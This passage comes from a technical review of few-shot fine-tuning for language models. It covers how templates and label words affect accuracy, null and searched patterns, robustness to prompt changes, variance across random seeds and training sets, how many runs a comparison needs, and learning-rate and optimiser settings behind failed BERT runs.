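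On SST-2, replacing the label words "great" and "terrible" with the unrelated words "cat" and "dog" lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, while swapping "great" and "terrible" lowered it by 9.5. With the words swapped, the model initially gives the wrong answer a higher probability, and training has to reverse this first. Accuracy then also depends much more on the choice of training examples. Gao and colleagues had no explanation for why "cat" worked better than "dog" as the word for a positive review.

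*Pre-trained Token-replaced Detection Model as Few-shot Learner* (2022) reports a similar experiment with RoBERTa-base and ELECTRA-base. On SST-2, sensible label words always beat reversed or irrelevant ones. The paper found no such rule for templates. On MNLI, RoBERTa did best with a full stop after the premise and ELECTRA with a question mark.

The best pattern also changes with the task. When Schick and Schütze trained PET with GPT-3's pattern instead of their own set, accuracy rose on RTE but fell a lot on MultiRC. Combining all the patterns gave a better average over three tasks than either set alone.

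### Instructions for the wrong task

Schick and Schütze presented patterns as a way to tell the model what the task is. If that is how they help, a pattern that describes the wrong task should slow learning. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested this with more than 30 hand-written patterns for entailment, all with "yes" and "no" as the label words.

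They fine-tuned ALBERT, three sizes of T5 and three versions of T0, a T5 model already trained on written instructions for dozens of other datasets. The models with up to 3 billion parameters were trained on between 4 and 256 examples, and those with 11 billion on 16. GPT-3 received 16 examples in its prompt. They ran each experiment on four separately drawn sets of examples. The last column of the table shows how many of these eight models did significantly worse on RTE than they did with instructive templates.

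| Category | What the template adds to the premise and hypothesis | Models doing worse |
|---|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that" | – |
| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as" | 4 |
| Extremely misleading | "is this a sports news?" | 3 |
| Irrelevant | A sentence about boiling bonito flakes | 0 |
| Empty | Nothing | 7 |

Models learned as fast when the template contained an irrelevant remark about soup stock as when it asked a proper question, at every number of examples. Misleading templates slowed some models down, but not consistently. The T0 models with 3 and 11 billion parameters did better with moderately misleading templates than with extremely misleading ones, while ALBERT did better with the extreme ones.

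ALBERT's accuracy with 32 examples had a standard deviation of 6.3 points, so a significance test could miss a small difference. Webson and Pavlick acknowledge this and base their argument on how close the averages were.

The models were using the template at least to some extent, since empty and misleading templates worked less well than the others. Part of the benefit probably comes from a template's layout. Webson and Pavlick kept punctuation the same across categories, so an irrelevant template could still end with the hypothesis in quotation marks and a question mark, which looks like a yes/no question about the hypothesis whatever text comes before it. They also found that punctuation had a large effect on irrelevant templates but little on instructive ones, which suggests that a clear instruction can make up for a poor layout.

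The labelled examples may also make the instruction redundant. With no labelled examples, T0++, the version of T0 trained on the most datasets, did significantly better with instructive templates than with any other category. After training on 16 examples, it no longer did significantly better with instructive templates than with irrelevant or extremely misleading ones.

Even before training, though, T0++ did not follow instructions literally. It scored 78% on RTE when the question in the template was whether the text was grammatically correct, the same as with a proper entailment question. Every RTE example is grammatical, so a model that followed the template literally would always have answered "yes" and scored 52.7%.

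These results are evidence against the idea that a pattern speeds up few-shot fine-tuning mainly by describing the task. They don't show that the models couldn't use a description, since a model that can work out the task from 16 examples hardly needs one.

Label words mattered much more. With ALBERT's best instructive template and 32 examples, using "yes" for entailment and "no" for the other label gave a median accuracy 22.2 points higher than the reverse. Models also learned more slowly with words of similar meaning, such as "agree" and "disagree", than with "yes" and "no", and the gap took 256 examples to close. With arbitrary words such as "cat" and "dog", models often failed to reach 60% with 64 examples. T0 even learned faster with a template that asked whether the paragraph starts with "the" and used "yes" and "no" than with a proper entailment question that used "cat" and "dog".

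Using "cat" and "dog" as label words did little harm in Gao and colleagues' experiment on film reviews. The task may explain the difference from the entailment results, although the models also differed. A pretrained model probably separates good reviews from bad ones so clearly that a few examples can teach it to use any two words as labels. Its knowledge of entailment may be much harder to draw on without words like "yes" and "no".

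### Training with no pattern at all

Logan, Balažević and colleagues (2021), in *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters*, removed the template entirely. Their null patterns contain only the input texts and a blank, with the usual label words. They trained RoBERTa-large and ALBERT-xxlarge on eight tasks with 16 examples per class (K = 16), used another 16 per class for validation, and repeated this for ten draws of examples.

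Logan and colleagues also tried training only the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds to its output, which make up about 0.1% of a model's weights. Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2021) introduced this method in *BitFit* and found it competitive with full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. The averages below come from Logan and colleagues' scores on the eight tasks. The scores are F1 for CB, MRPC and QQP and accuracy for the rest.

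| Method | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | 54.0 | 37.1 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 61.3 | 58.1 |
| Hand-written pattern, all weights | 72.1 | 74.2 |
| Null pattern, all weights | 69.9 | 70.0 |
| Hand-written pattern, bias terms only | 72.6 | 74.2 |
| Null pattern, bias terms only | 72.5 | 65.4 |

With all weights trained, removing the template lowered scores by 2 to 4 points on average but preserved most of the lead over standard fine-tuning. Some losses were much larger, with RoBERTa dropping from 68.8% to 54.6% on RTE, barely above the majority-class baseline, and ALBERT from 73.5% to 53.7% on BoolQ. Logan and colleagues recommend combining null patterns with bias-only training. That combination worked very well for RoBERTa, but for ALBERT it was almost 9 points worse than bias-only training with a template.

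Null patterns did surprisingly well against templates that Logan and colleagues wrote by intuition, without any tuning. Their entailment templates had the form "Premise: … Hypothesis: … Label: ____". These label the parts of the task clearly but put the blank at the end, which lowered the score of Gao and colleagues' model by 11 points on SNLI. The null patterns for entailment put the blank between the two sentences, so its position may account for some of this result. That explanation would also fit Webson and Pavlick's findings. Empty templates did badly as a group in their experiments, but with the blank between the sentences, ALBERT learned almost as fast from an empty template as from an average instructive one.

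Logan and colleagues also combined null patterns with randomly chosen label words, so no part of the format was designed by a person. These models still did significantly better than standard fine-tuning on three of the tasks with RoBERTa and five with ALBERT. Part of the advantage of pattern-based fine-tuning must therefore come from reusing the pretrained layer that scores words, regardless of the pattern's wording.

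They conclude that the wording of a prompt is extremely important only when the model is not fine-tuned. Their experiments compare prompt formats after fine-tuning, and they rely on earlier work for the effect without it. Mosbach and colleagues' results with OPT support the claim that wording matters without fine-tuning, since accuracy with in-context learning depended heavily on the pattern and verbaliser.

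### Patterns found by search

If people can't predict which format will work, a search algorithm might do better. *Revisiting Automated Prompting* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared two search methods with hand-written patterns, fine-tuning RoBERTa-large in every case. AutoPrompt uses gradients to choose ten tokens to add to the input, and it also picks the label words. Differentiable prompts start from a hand-written pattern and train the pattern's words and the label words as vectors.

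Across six test sets and four values of K (the number of examples per class) from 8 to 1,000, hand-written patterns came first in 13 of 24 comparisons and second in another 8. AutoPrompt sometimes failed badly. On MNLI with K = 100, it scored 42.3%, compared with 74.1% for the hand-written pattern and 63.1% for standard fine-tuning. Its choice of label words may be the reason. For film reviews with K = 16, it chose "worthless" for negative and "Kom" for positive. For MNLI with K = 32, it chose "Alicia", "historians" and "BF". It found "worse" and "Excellent" for film reviews only when K reached 1,000.

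However, the comparison favours the hand-written patterns, because Zhou and colleagues tried four to six of them on each dataset at K = 16 and reported only the best, using the same score they had used to select it. The table also gives the average and worst scores of the hand-written patterns for three of the datasets.

| Dataset, K = 16 | Hand-written, best | Hand-written, average | Hand-written, worst | AutoPrompt | Differentiable |
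|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 74.1 | 64.1 | 50.0 | 53.4 | 59.5 |
| MNLI, new genres | 60.2 | 56.4 | 49.4 | 35.6 | 59.4 |
| Offensive tweets (F1) | 46.7 | 40.9 | 36.8 | 42.5 | 37.2 |

An average hand-written pattern would still have beaten both search methods on QNLI, but it would have lost to differentiable prompts on MNLI and to AutoPrompt on the tweets. Wording can still matter after fine-tuning, since one sensible-looking pattern scored 74% on QNLI and another was no better than guessing.

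Automatic search works better when its choices are more constrained. Gao and colleagues used T5 to generate patterns around hand-picked label words. These patterns matched hand-written ones on SST-2 and SNLI and beat them by 3.4 points on TREC and 1.7 on MRPC. Searching for label words with a fixed pattern improved results on TREC and MRPC but worsened them on SST-2 and SNLI. With 16 examples per class, many odd words will fit the training data by luck, and one of the top results for SNLI used "Hi" as the word for entailment.

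### Training in one format and testing in another

The experiments described so far tested each fine-tuned model in the format it was trained on. Recent work on decoder models has more often changed the format between training and testing, though most of it used far more than a few dozen labelled examples.

Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, tested Qwen3 models before and after training them with LoRA on 10,000 query-passage pairs. The models judged whether a passage answers a search query, with "Relevant" and "Irrelevant" as the label words. Choi used the same instruction throughout training and ten other wordings for testing. The table gives the standard deviation across those ten wordings, in points on a ranking score out of 100.

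| Model | Before training | After training, short instruction | After training, detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.1 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Training on a single wording made the two smaller models much less sensitive to other wordings. The smallest model's score on the worst wording rose from 20 to 48 with the short training instruction. The 8-billion-parameter model was not very sensitive before training, and neither the short nor the detailed instruction changed its sensitivity by a statistically reliable amount. The difference between the effects of these two instructions was reliable, and a third instruction, also longer than the short one, gave almost the same result as the detailed one. Gemma-2-9B showed a weaker difference in the same direction, and Mistral-7B showed none.

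The method used to read a model's answer can affect whether training appears to make the model more sensitive to wording. On a product-search task, training seemed to make Qwen3-8B more sensitive when Choi let it write its answer freely, but not when Choi compared the probabilities of the two label words, as pattern-based classifiers do. Formatting errors don't explain the difference, because the model's free answers were valid labels more than 99% of the time.

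Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *PAFT*, trained LLaMA3-8B with LoRA on five reasoning and reading datasets and tested it on prompts it had not seen. Training with one hand-written prompt reduced the standard deviation across prompts from an average of 8.4 points to 4.8, with a drop on all five datasets. This contradicts the paper's claim that fine-tuning with a fixed prompt undermines robustness to other prompts. The results do show that the remaining sensitivity can be serious and that training on varied prompts reduces it. Switching among hundreds of generated prompts during training lowered the standard deviation to 1.6 and raised average accuracy from 81.9% to 87.6%.

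Smaller experiments also found that training in one format carries over to others. In *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025), small GPT-2-type models fine-tuned on film reviews in one format stayed accurate when the test used a question-and-answer layout, or "good" and "bad" as the label words. With prompting alone, accuracy dropped sharply for "good" and "bad". In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), 12 models were trained with one template to produce random numbers from a stated distribution. Each trained model did better with its worst wording than its untrained version did with its best.

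In *The Price of Format* (2025), models solved mathematical word problems and followed detailed instructions best when the test used the training format. The format made little difference to pronoun resolution or factual questions, and a simpler format worked better for writing code.

Robustness to new wordings of a familiar task doesn't extend to new tasks. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from other kinds of task. The gap between the best and worst template was still 40 to 57% of performance, even with methods designed to reduce it. Training with several templates but only one per batch gave the most reliable gains. On Llama3.2-1B, it raised the worst template's score from 0.21 to 0.36 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer.

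The wording used in training can also affect tasks other than the one being trained. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training Prompt Matters*, fine-tuned models on one task after another and tried 20 paraphrases of the prompt for the second task. Accuracy on that task was nearly the same for all of them. But in one sequence, Llama-2-7b-chat's performance on the earlier task ranged from 65% below to 91% above its result with the original prompt. Prompts on which the model had a lower loss before training tended to harm earlier performance less.

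Patterns with similar average accuracies can also disagree on individual examples. Sadrieh's (2026) master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, which is the source of the experiments on 48 datasets, found that a template was rarely the best or worst on every example. On average, 54% of the variability in scores on individual examples came from particular combinations of template and example, and on WiC the figure was above 70%. If patterns make different mistakes, combining them should help. On MNLI, Gao and colleagues' ensemble of models trained with 20 generated patterns scored 4.4 points higher than a model trained with one hand-written pattern.

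## Repeated runs with different seeds and different labelled examples

Training the same model twice on the same 32 labelled examples, with the same patterns but different random seeds, can give accuracies more than ten points apart. Drawing a different 32 examples can change the result by a similar amount. Many of the differences between patterns and methods in the previous sections are smaller than that, so they could be due to chance unless the researchers averaged over enough runs.

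### What changes from run to run

Four things usually vary at random between fine-tuning runs:

- The labelled examples, which depend on the data seed.
- Their order. Each weight update uses one small batch, and the next batch starts from the weights that the last one left behind.
- Dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's internal values (often 10%) at each training step so that the model doesn't rely too heavily on any of them.
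- The initial values of any new layer.

Pattern-based fine-tuning adds no new layer with random initial values, so every run starts from exactly the same model. The order of the training examples and dropout still differ between runs, and the labelled examples can too. Adding LoRA reintroduces some random initial values, in matrix A, which affect the direction of the first updates.

A seed controls different things in different code. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on vision-language models, changing the seed changed the initial weights and dropout but not the data order, so the reported standard deviations are probably too low. Fixing the seed doesn't guarantee identical runs, because parallel hardware can add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding. *AQLoRA* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.24 points over three runs of a small language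 model with the same seed, and 0.25 over six runs with different seeds.

### Thousands of runs on full datasets

In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) gave an early demonstration of how much seeds matter. They fine-tuned BERT-large with a new classification layer 2,100 times on the full training sets of RTE (2,500 examples), MRPC (3,700), CoLA (8,600) and SST-2 (67,000), varying only the seeds within each dataset. On the three smaller datasets, they combined 25 initialisations of the new layer with 25 data orders, for 625 runs per dataset. The table gives standard deviations in points.

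| Runs compared | MRPC | RTE | CoLA | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 6.1 | 6.9 | 10.1 | 0.3 |
| Same initialisation, different orders | 5.8 | 6.6 | 9.0 | 0.3 |
| Same order, different initialisations | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.5 | 0.2 |

Part of the spread on the three smaller datasets comes from failed runs, which did about as well as always predicting the most common label.

Dodge and colleagues conclude that initialisation and order contribute about equally, and the table suggests that neither does much by itself. If they had equal effects that added independently, fixing one would have cut the standard deviation on RTE from 6.9 to 4.9, but it only fell to 6.6 or 6.7. Most of the variation must come from particular combinations of initialisation and order, or from randomness that the experiment didn't control. Removing the new layer, as a pattern does, may therefore do little to stabilise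 training.

Dodge and colleagues tested whether some seeds are better than others by comparing the best and worst seeds, which they picked after seeing the results. The differences were significant, but the best and worst of 25 equally good seeds would typically differ by chance with a p-value of about 0.01. The p-values for data order on the three smaller datasets were between 0.003 and 0.011, so they are weak evidence that some data orders are better. The evidence for good initialisations is stronger, because one initialisation ranked first on RTE and CoLA, second on MRPC and third on SST-2.

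The best RTE run scored 77.3%, about 7 points higher than earlier papers had reported for the same model. Someone who tried a new method with many seeds and reported only the best run could easily mistake a gain like this for an effect of the method.

### Failed runs with a few dozen labels

In *MEAL*, Köksal, Schick and Schütze (2022) found similar instability in pattern-based fine-tuning with 16 examples per class. They used ALBERT-xxlarge with PET's default settings but no unlabelled text. In most experiments, they trained one model on four patterns at once and averaged its scores over the patterns at test time.

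Köksal and colleagues compared two runs on RTE that used the same 32 examples and differed only in the seed. One reached 71.5% validation accuracy and the other 58.5%, yet both had almost no training loss. To find out why, they mixed the weight changes from the two runs in various proportions and measured the loss and accuracy of each mixture. Both models lay in a large region where the training loss was below 0.0001, and most of that region had poor validation accuracy. So 32 examples were too few to distinguish good solutions from bad ones, and small differences in dropout and the order of the examples determined which kind the model reached.

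This makes few-shot failures harder to detect than many failures on full datasets, in which the model never learns its own training examples. The two runs would look equally successful to a user with 32 labels and no validation set.

Accuracy on RTE varied by up to 23.5 points across 20 runs on the same examples, and by up to 13.7 points across different training sets. This doesn't show that seeds matter more than examples, because the best and worst of 20 runs will naturally be further apart than the best and worst of five training sets. Standard deviations allow a fairer comparison. To measure the effect of the examples, Köksal and colleagues averaged the predictions of five runs on each training set, which removes much of the variation between runs.

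| Task | N | Between single runs | Between ensembles of five runs | Between training sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 32 | 4.9 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| SST-2 | 32 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| MRPC | 32 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| SST-5 | 80 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| TREC | 96 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 2.3 |

The choice of examples mattered somewhat more than the seed on every task except SST-5, a version of SST-2 with five grades of sentiment. The MRPC figures warrant caution because average accuracy was about 68%, no better than always answering "equivalent".

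Köksal and colleagues propose the ensembles in the table as a remedy. Averaging the predictions of five runs roughly halved the standard deviation and raised average accuracy over the five tasks from 71.8% to 72.8%. Ensembling also protects against the worst runs. On one SST-2 training set, single runs averaged 87.4% but the worst scored 77.6%, while the worst ensemble scored 87.8%.

Averaging the predictions of five models takes five times as much computation as using one, in training and in use. Averaging their weights instead produces a single model that takes no more computation to use than any one of the five. Weight averaging was about as stable as prediction averaging and reached 72.4%, though it didn't improve accuracy when each model had trained on only one pattern. Longer training at a lower learning rate reduced the spread even more but usually lowered accuracy.

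An ensemble cannot make up for an unlucky set of examples, so Köksal and colleagues also looked for a better way to choose which texts to label. Choosing the texts on which the untrained model's predictions were least certain did worse than choosing at random. Their own method groups unlabelled texts by the model's predictions under each pattern and draws equally from every group. It draws 1,000 sets this way and keeps the one on which predictions differ most between patterns. Average accuracy was 73.9%, compared with 72.6% for random choice. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because there were only five sets per task and the standard deviation between sets was typically 2 to 3 points.

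### Measuring one source at a time

If the sources of randomness act in combination, it is hard to say how much each one matters. A researcher who takes one set of examples and shuffles it learns the effect of order for that set only. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, deal with this by averaging over the other sources. To measure the effect of order, for example, they proceed as follows:

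1. Fix everything else, do ten runs with different orders, and calculate the standard deviation and the mean.
2. Repeat this with other choices of everything else, 100 times for fine-tuning and 20 times for in-context learning.
3. Average the standard deviations. The result, c, is the contribution of order.
4. Calculate the standard deviation of the means. The result, m, is the contribution of everything else.

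The importance score is then

$$\text{importance} = \frac{c - m}{g}$$

where g is the standard deviation when everything varies at once. A positive score means that order contributes more than all the other sources together.

This averaging can reverse a conclusion about how much the order of examples matters. Pecher and colleagues shuffled a single set of examples in the prompt of Flan-T5, a small instruction-trained model, and got a standard deviation of 3.0 points on SST-2, more than the 2.2 points they got by varying everything. When they averaged over 20 sets of choices, order contributed only 0.9 points.

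Their fine-tuning experiments used BERT-base and RoBERTa-base with a new classification layer and 1,000 labelled examples, a fifth of which they kept for validation. Across seven datasets, the split between training and test data had the highest average importance (0.52), followed by the choice of examples to label (0.34). Data order and initialisation scored 0.25 and 0.19 on datasets with two classes. On datasets with more classes, data order scored −0.14, and initialisation scored −0.30 for BERT and 0.04 for RoBERTa.

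For in-context learning with two examples per class, the choice of prompt examples was usually the most important source of variation, with an average importance score of 0.25. This choice mattered less with more examples. For Zephyr-7B on SST-2, its score fell from 0.39 with two examples per class to 0.02 with ten. The order of the examples mattered mainly on datasets with more than two classes.

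Some of the fine-tuning score of 0.52 may be noise in measuring accuracy, because a new division of the data also changes the test examples. The four sources couldn't each outweigh the other three if their effects were simply added together, but they can if they act mostly in combination. In the extreme case, where any change gives a completely fresh result, every source would score about 0.68, because the mean of ten runs varies only about a third as much as a single run. The positive scores on two-class datasets therefore agree with the pattern in Dodge and colleagues' experiment.

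Pecher and colleagues didn't test pattern-based fine-tuning or vary the number of fine-tuning labels, so their ranking may not hold with 32 examples. The results from *MEAL* suggest that the choice of examples ranks first there too, though by a small margin.

### Larger training sets and newer models

More labels don't reliably reduce the variation between seeds. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on 13 GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks, which had between 250 and 363,846 training examples. The standard deviation across seeds was under 0.1 points on QQP, the largest dataset, but 12.2 on MultiRC, which has 27,000 examples, and only 1.1 on CB, which has 250. RTE appears in both benchmarks with about 2,500 examples, and its standard deviation was 0.5 in the GLUE version and 18.2 in the SuperGLUE version, where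 the learning rate was twice as high. The training settings may therefore explain more of the instability than the amount of data does.

Average accuracy can also stay stable across seeds while individual answers change. On the GLUE version of RTE, two models trained with different seeds disagreed on 7% of the test pairs on average. Zhou and colleagues report a more extreme case on MRPC, with two models both right on only 52% of examples. This must be an error, since two models that are each right 90% of the time are both right at least 80% of the time.

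In May 2026, Lijing Wang's group followed this up with a possible explanation and a remedy in *Dynamic Scaled Gradient Descent for Stable Fine-Tuning for Classifications* (Bui and Wang, 2026). They compared a failed run with a successful one and found that in the failed run, the gradients from correctly and wrongly classified examples usually pointed in opposing directions. When these gradients cancel out, the weights hardly move and the model can get stuck giving every input the same label. Their method shrinks the gradients of the correctly classified examples, almost to zero at first and then gradually less as training continues.

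They tested the method with ten seeds on the full training sets of six tasks, which range from about 400 to 27,000 examples. For RoBERTa-large, it reduced the average standard deviation from 11.1 points to 1.4 and raised average accuracy from 78.7% to 85.8%. An ensemble of nine ordinary runs was about as accurate (85.3%), but an ensemble of five still had a standard deviation of 4.7 points, because a majority vote fails when most of the runs fail. The benefit was much smaller for Llama-3.2-1B, which was already more stable. The method may not help much with 32 labels, since the failed few-shot runs in *MEAL* had already learned to classify all their training examples.

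Very large models can be unstable too. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used LoRA to train a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek, on about 59,000 examples. Three runs that differed only in the seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap was larger than any difference they had found between single runs with different data or training procedures, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. In the low-scoring run, 41% of the answers lacked the required final line, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. Pattern-based fine-tuning can't fail in this way when it classifies by comparing the probabilities of label words, so the result may overstate its instability at that scale.

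Only one of these studies trained on a few dozen labels:

| Study | Model | Training examples | Runs per task | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodge and colleagues | BERT-large | 2,500 to 67,000 | 225 or 625 | 0.3 to 10.1 |
| Köksal and colleagues | ALBERT-xxlarge | 32 to 96 | 20 per training set | 0.9 to 4.9 |
| Zhou and colleagues | RoBERTa-large | 250 to 363,846 | 5 | 0.1 to 18.2 |
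| Bui and Wang, ordinary fine-tuning | RoBERTa-large | 400 to 27,000 | 10 | 5.3 to 15.7 |
| Bui and Wang, ordinary fine-tuning | Llama-3.2-1B | 400 to 27,000 | 10 | 0.8 to 6.1 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Qwen, 35 billion | 59,000 | 3 | 4.4 |

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a researcher compares two methods with n runs each, and that the results of both have a standard deviation of σ. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of

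$$s = \sigma\sqrt{2/n}$$

The usual significance test counts a difference as real if it is larger than 1.96s. If the true difference is δ, the measured one will be larger than δ − 0.84s in 80% of experiments. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power), δ − 0.84s must therefore equal 1.96s, so δ = 2.80s. Solving for n gives

$$n = \frac{2 \times 2.80^2 \, \sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

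The table applies this to three values of σ. The first and last are roughly what the *MEAL* results imply for SST-2 and RTE when both the seed and the training examples vary.

| σ | Runs to detect 5 points | 3 points | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 16 | 35 |
| 4 | 10 | 28 | 63 |
| 7.6 | 36 | 101 | 227 |

These numbers are slightly too low when n is small, because the researcher also has to estimate σ from the same few runs. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) is a tutorial on the exact tests for reinforcement learning, a field with the same problem.

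Most few-shot papers use far fewer runs. Schick and Schütze trained PET three times per pattern, Le Scao and Rush did four runs at each size, and Gao and colleagues drew five training sets. Three runs are still common, for example in *One Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on LoRA. With σ at 4 points, three runs per method can reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more, and five runs only differences of about 7 or more. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) cite a simulation in which comparisons of one run against one run missed three out of four real improvements. They used up to 15 seeds.

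*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026), which isn't about language models, checked how reliably its first five seeds could show a difference between methods. Using the spread of its actual runs, it simulated a competing method whose worst-case result was 50% worse than the paper's own. Five seeds detected the difference 33% of the time, 10 seeds 69% and 15 seeds 84%.

A few runs also give a poor estimate of σ. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that their three results are compatible with any σ from 2.3 to 27.7 points. In *AQLoRA*, one method looked significantly less reproducible than another after three runs each, but the difference disappeared after a fourth run of each. Occasional failures are especially easy to miss. If one run in ten fails, there is a 73% chance that three runs will all succeed, and a 59% chance that five will.

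The spread can also differ greatly between methods. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) reports three runs of each method on a 60-million-parameter model that writes database queries. Full fine-tuning scored 71.2%, 70.0% and 69.8%, while LoRA with a rank of 2 scored 38.6%, 27.8% and 27.6%.

For few-shot learning, it makes a big difference whether the extra runs use new examples or only new seeds. Let σ_D be the standard deviation between training sets and σ_R the standard deviation between runs on the same set. With D training sets and R runs on each, the average has a variance of

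$$\frac{\sigma_D^2}{D} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{DR}$$

Running more seeds on the same training set reduces only the error due to seeds, not the error due to the choice of examples. With the RTE standard deviations from *MEAL* (5.8 points for the choice of examples and 4.9 for seeds), five runs on one training set give a standard error of 6.2 points, while one run on each of five sets gives 3.4. A researcher with a full dataset should therefore draw a new training set for each run. A user with only 32 labels can't do this, and so can't tell from repeated runs whether those 32 were a lucky choice.

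Using the same draws for both methods can also reduce the number of runs needed, because an unusually good or bad set of examples then tends to affect both. If the two methods' results have a correlation of ρ across draws, the number of runs is multiplied by 1 − ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the 28 runs for a 3-point difference to 14. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends estimating the spread of the paired differences from a pilot of about ten seeds, which is more than most of these studies ran in total for each method.

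## Sweeps over learning rate, batch size and training length

Fine-tuning a model on a few labels requires choosing a learning rate, a batch size and a training length. A sweep repeats the training with several values of each setting to measure its effect. Sweeps on BERT showed that poor settings caused many failed runs, and sweeps on LoRA showed that most differences between competing methods disappear once each has a suitable learning rate. Most of this work used at least 1,000 labelled examples, so the best settings for 16 or 32 examples are less clear.

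### What the settings do when examples are few

Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate or less at each update. The learning rate times the number of updates therefore limits how far a model can move from its pretrained weights. Halving the rate and doubling the updates leaves that limit unchanged, so the two settings can partly substitute for each other, although large steps can overshoot a good solution. Many recipes include a warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually from zero over the first updates, when Adam's running averages still rest on very few gradients.

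The batch size is the number of examples that contribute to each update. On a large dataset, smaller batches give noisier gradients, but with 16 training examples, any batch size of 16 or more uses the whole training set in every update. Raising the batch size from 16 to 32 or shuffling the examples then changes nothing, so runs on the same data differ mainly in dropout. A batch size of 4 would give four noisier updates per pass instead of one.

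Papers usually state the training length in epochs, or passes through the training set. With N examples, batch size B and E epochs, the number of updates is

$$U = E \times \lceil N/B \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up, since the last batch may be only partly full. In their comparison of fine-tuning with in-context learning, Mosbach and colleagues trained every OPT model for 40 epochs at batch size 32. That gives 40 updates for 16 examples and 160 for 128. (Their own formula has no rounding and would give 20 updates for 16 examples, but a pass through the data takes at least one update.)

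Models trained on 128 examples also received four times as many updates as those trained on 16. The larger OPT models did better on HANS with 128 examples than with 16, and longer training may have contributed. In some OPT-13B runs on 128 examples, accuracy on HANS changed dramatically after 75 updates, but runs on 16 examples stop at 40 with these settings. Comparing 16 with 32 examples better isolates the effect of more data, because both take 40 updates.

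To separate the two effects, a study would need all four combinations in this table, which shows how many passes each would take at batch size 32:

| Training examples | 40 updates | 160 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 40 passes | 160 passes |
| 128 | 10 passes | 40 passes |

Comparing runs within a row shows the effect of training length, and comparing them within a column shows the effect of data. Mosbach and colleagues ran only the top-left and bottom-right combinations.

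### Why BERT runs failed

*On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) had already separated the effects of dataset size and training length in this way, though with far more examples. Many researchers blamed small datasets for the unstable results of standard fine-tuning. To test this, Mosbach et al. trained BERT-large on 1,000 examples each from CoLA, MRPC and QNLI, using 25 seeds. Three passes, the usual recipe, take about 190 updates at their batch size of 16, and many of these runs failed. They then trained on the same examples for as many updates as three passes through the full dataset would take, about 690 for MRPC and 19,600 for QNLI. Only one run failed, on CoLA, and the spread between seeds was almost as small as with the full data. More updates can therefore prevent failures, but average performance was still lower than with the full data on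 all three tasks.

The failed runs also showed catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task erases what the model learned before, but this looks like a consequence of the failure rather than its cause, as another common explanation held. Their training loss on RTE had stayed near 0.69, the value for giving both labels equal probability, so they had never learned the new task. They had become worse at predicting words, but restoring the pretrained weights in about the top 10 of the 24 layers was often enough to recover this ability, so the damage was mostly in those layers.

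They propose vanishing gradients as the cause. In a failed run, the gradients were large enough in the top layers but close to zero in the lower ones, so most of the network hardly changed. In a successful run, the gradients also started small but began to grow after about 70 updates. By the end of training, they were nearly a hundred times larger than in the failed run.

Part of the problem was a detail of the optimiser. Adam's running averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. The standard algorithm corrects for this, which amounts to multiplying the learning rate at update t by

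$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{1-\beta_1^t}$$

where β₁ and β₂, usually 0.9 and 0.999, set how slowly the two averages change. The original BERT code left this correction out, and many other libraries copied it. Without the correction, the first update is 3.2 times too large, the tenth 6.5 times, the 40th 5 times and the 160th 2.6 times. By the 1,000th, the error is down to about 26%. A long run on a large dataset soon leaves the affected stage behind, but a few-shot run of 40 or 160 updates would spend its whole length there.

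Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow recommend a small learning rate (0.00002) with bias correction, a warm-up over the first 10% of updates, and 20 epochs instead of three. The table gives mean scores over 25 seeds, with standard deviations in brackets. Mixout is an earlier remedy that randomly resets weights to their pretrained values during training.

| Recipe | RTE | MRPC (F1) | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
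| Usual, 3 epochs | 50.9 (4.5) | 84.0 (3.9) | 45.6 (25.6) |
| Mixout | 65.3 (7.9) | 87.8 (3.8) | 51.9 (20.9) |
| Recommended, 20 epochs | 67.3 (2.7) | 90.3 (0.8) | 62.1 (1.8) |

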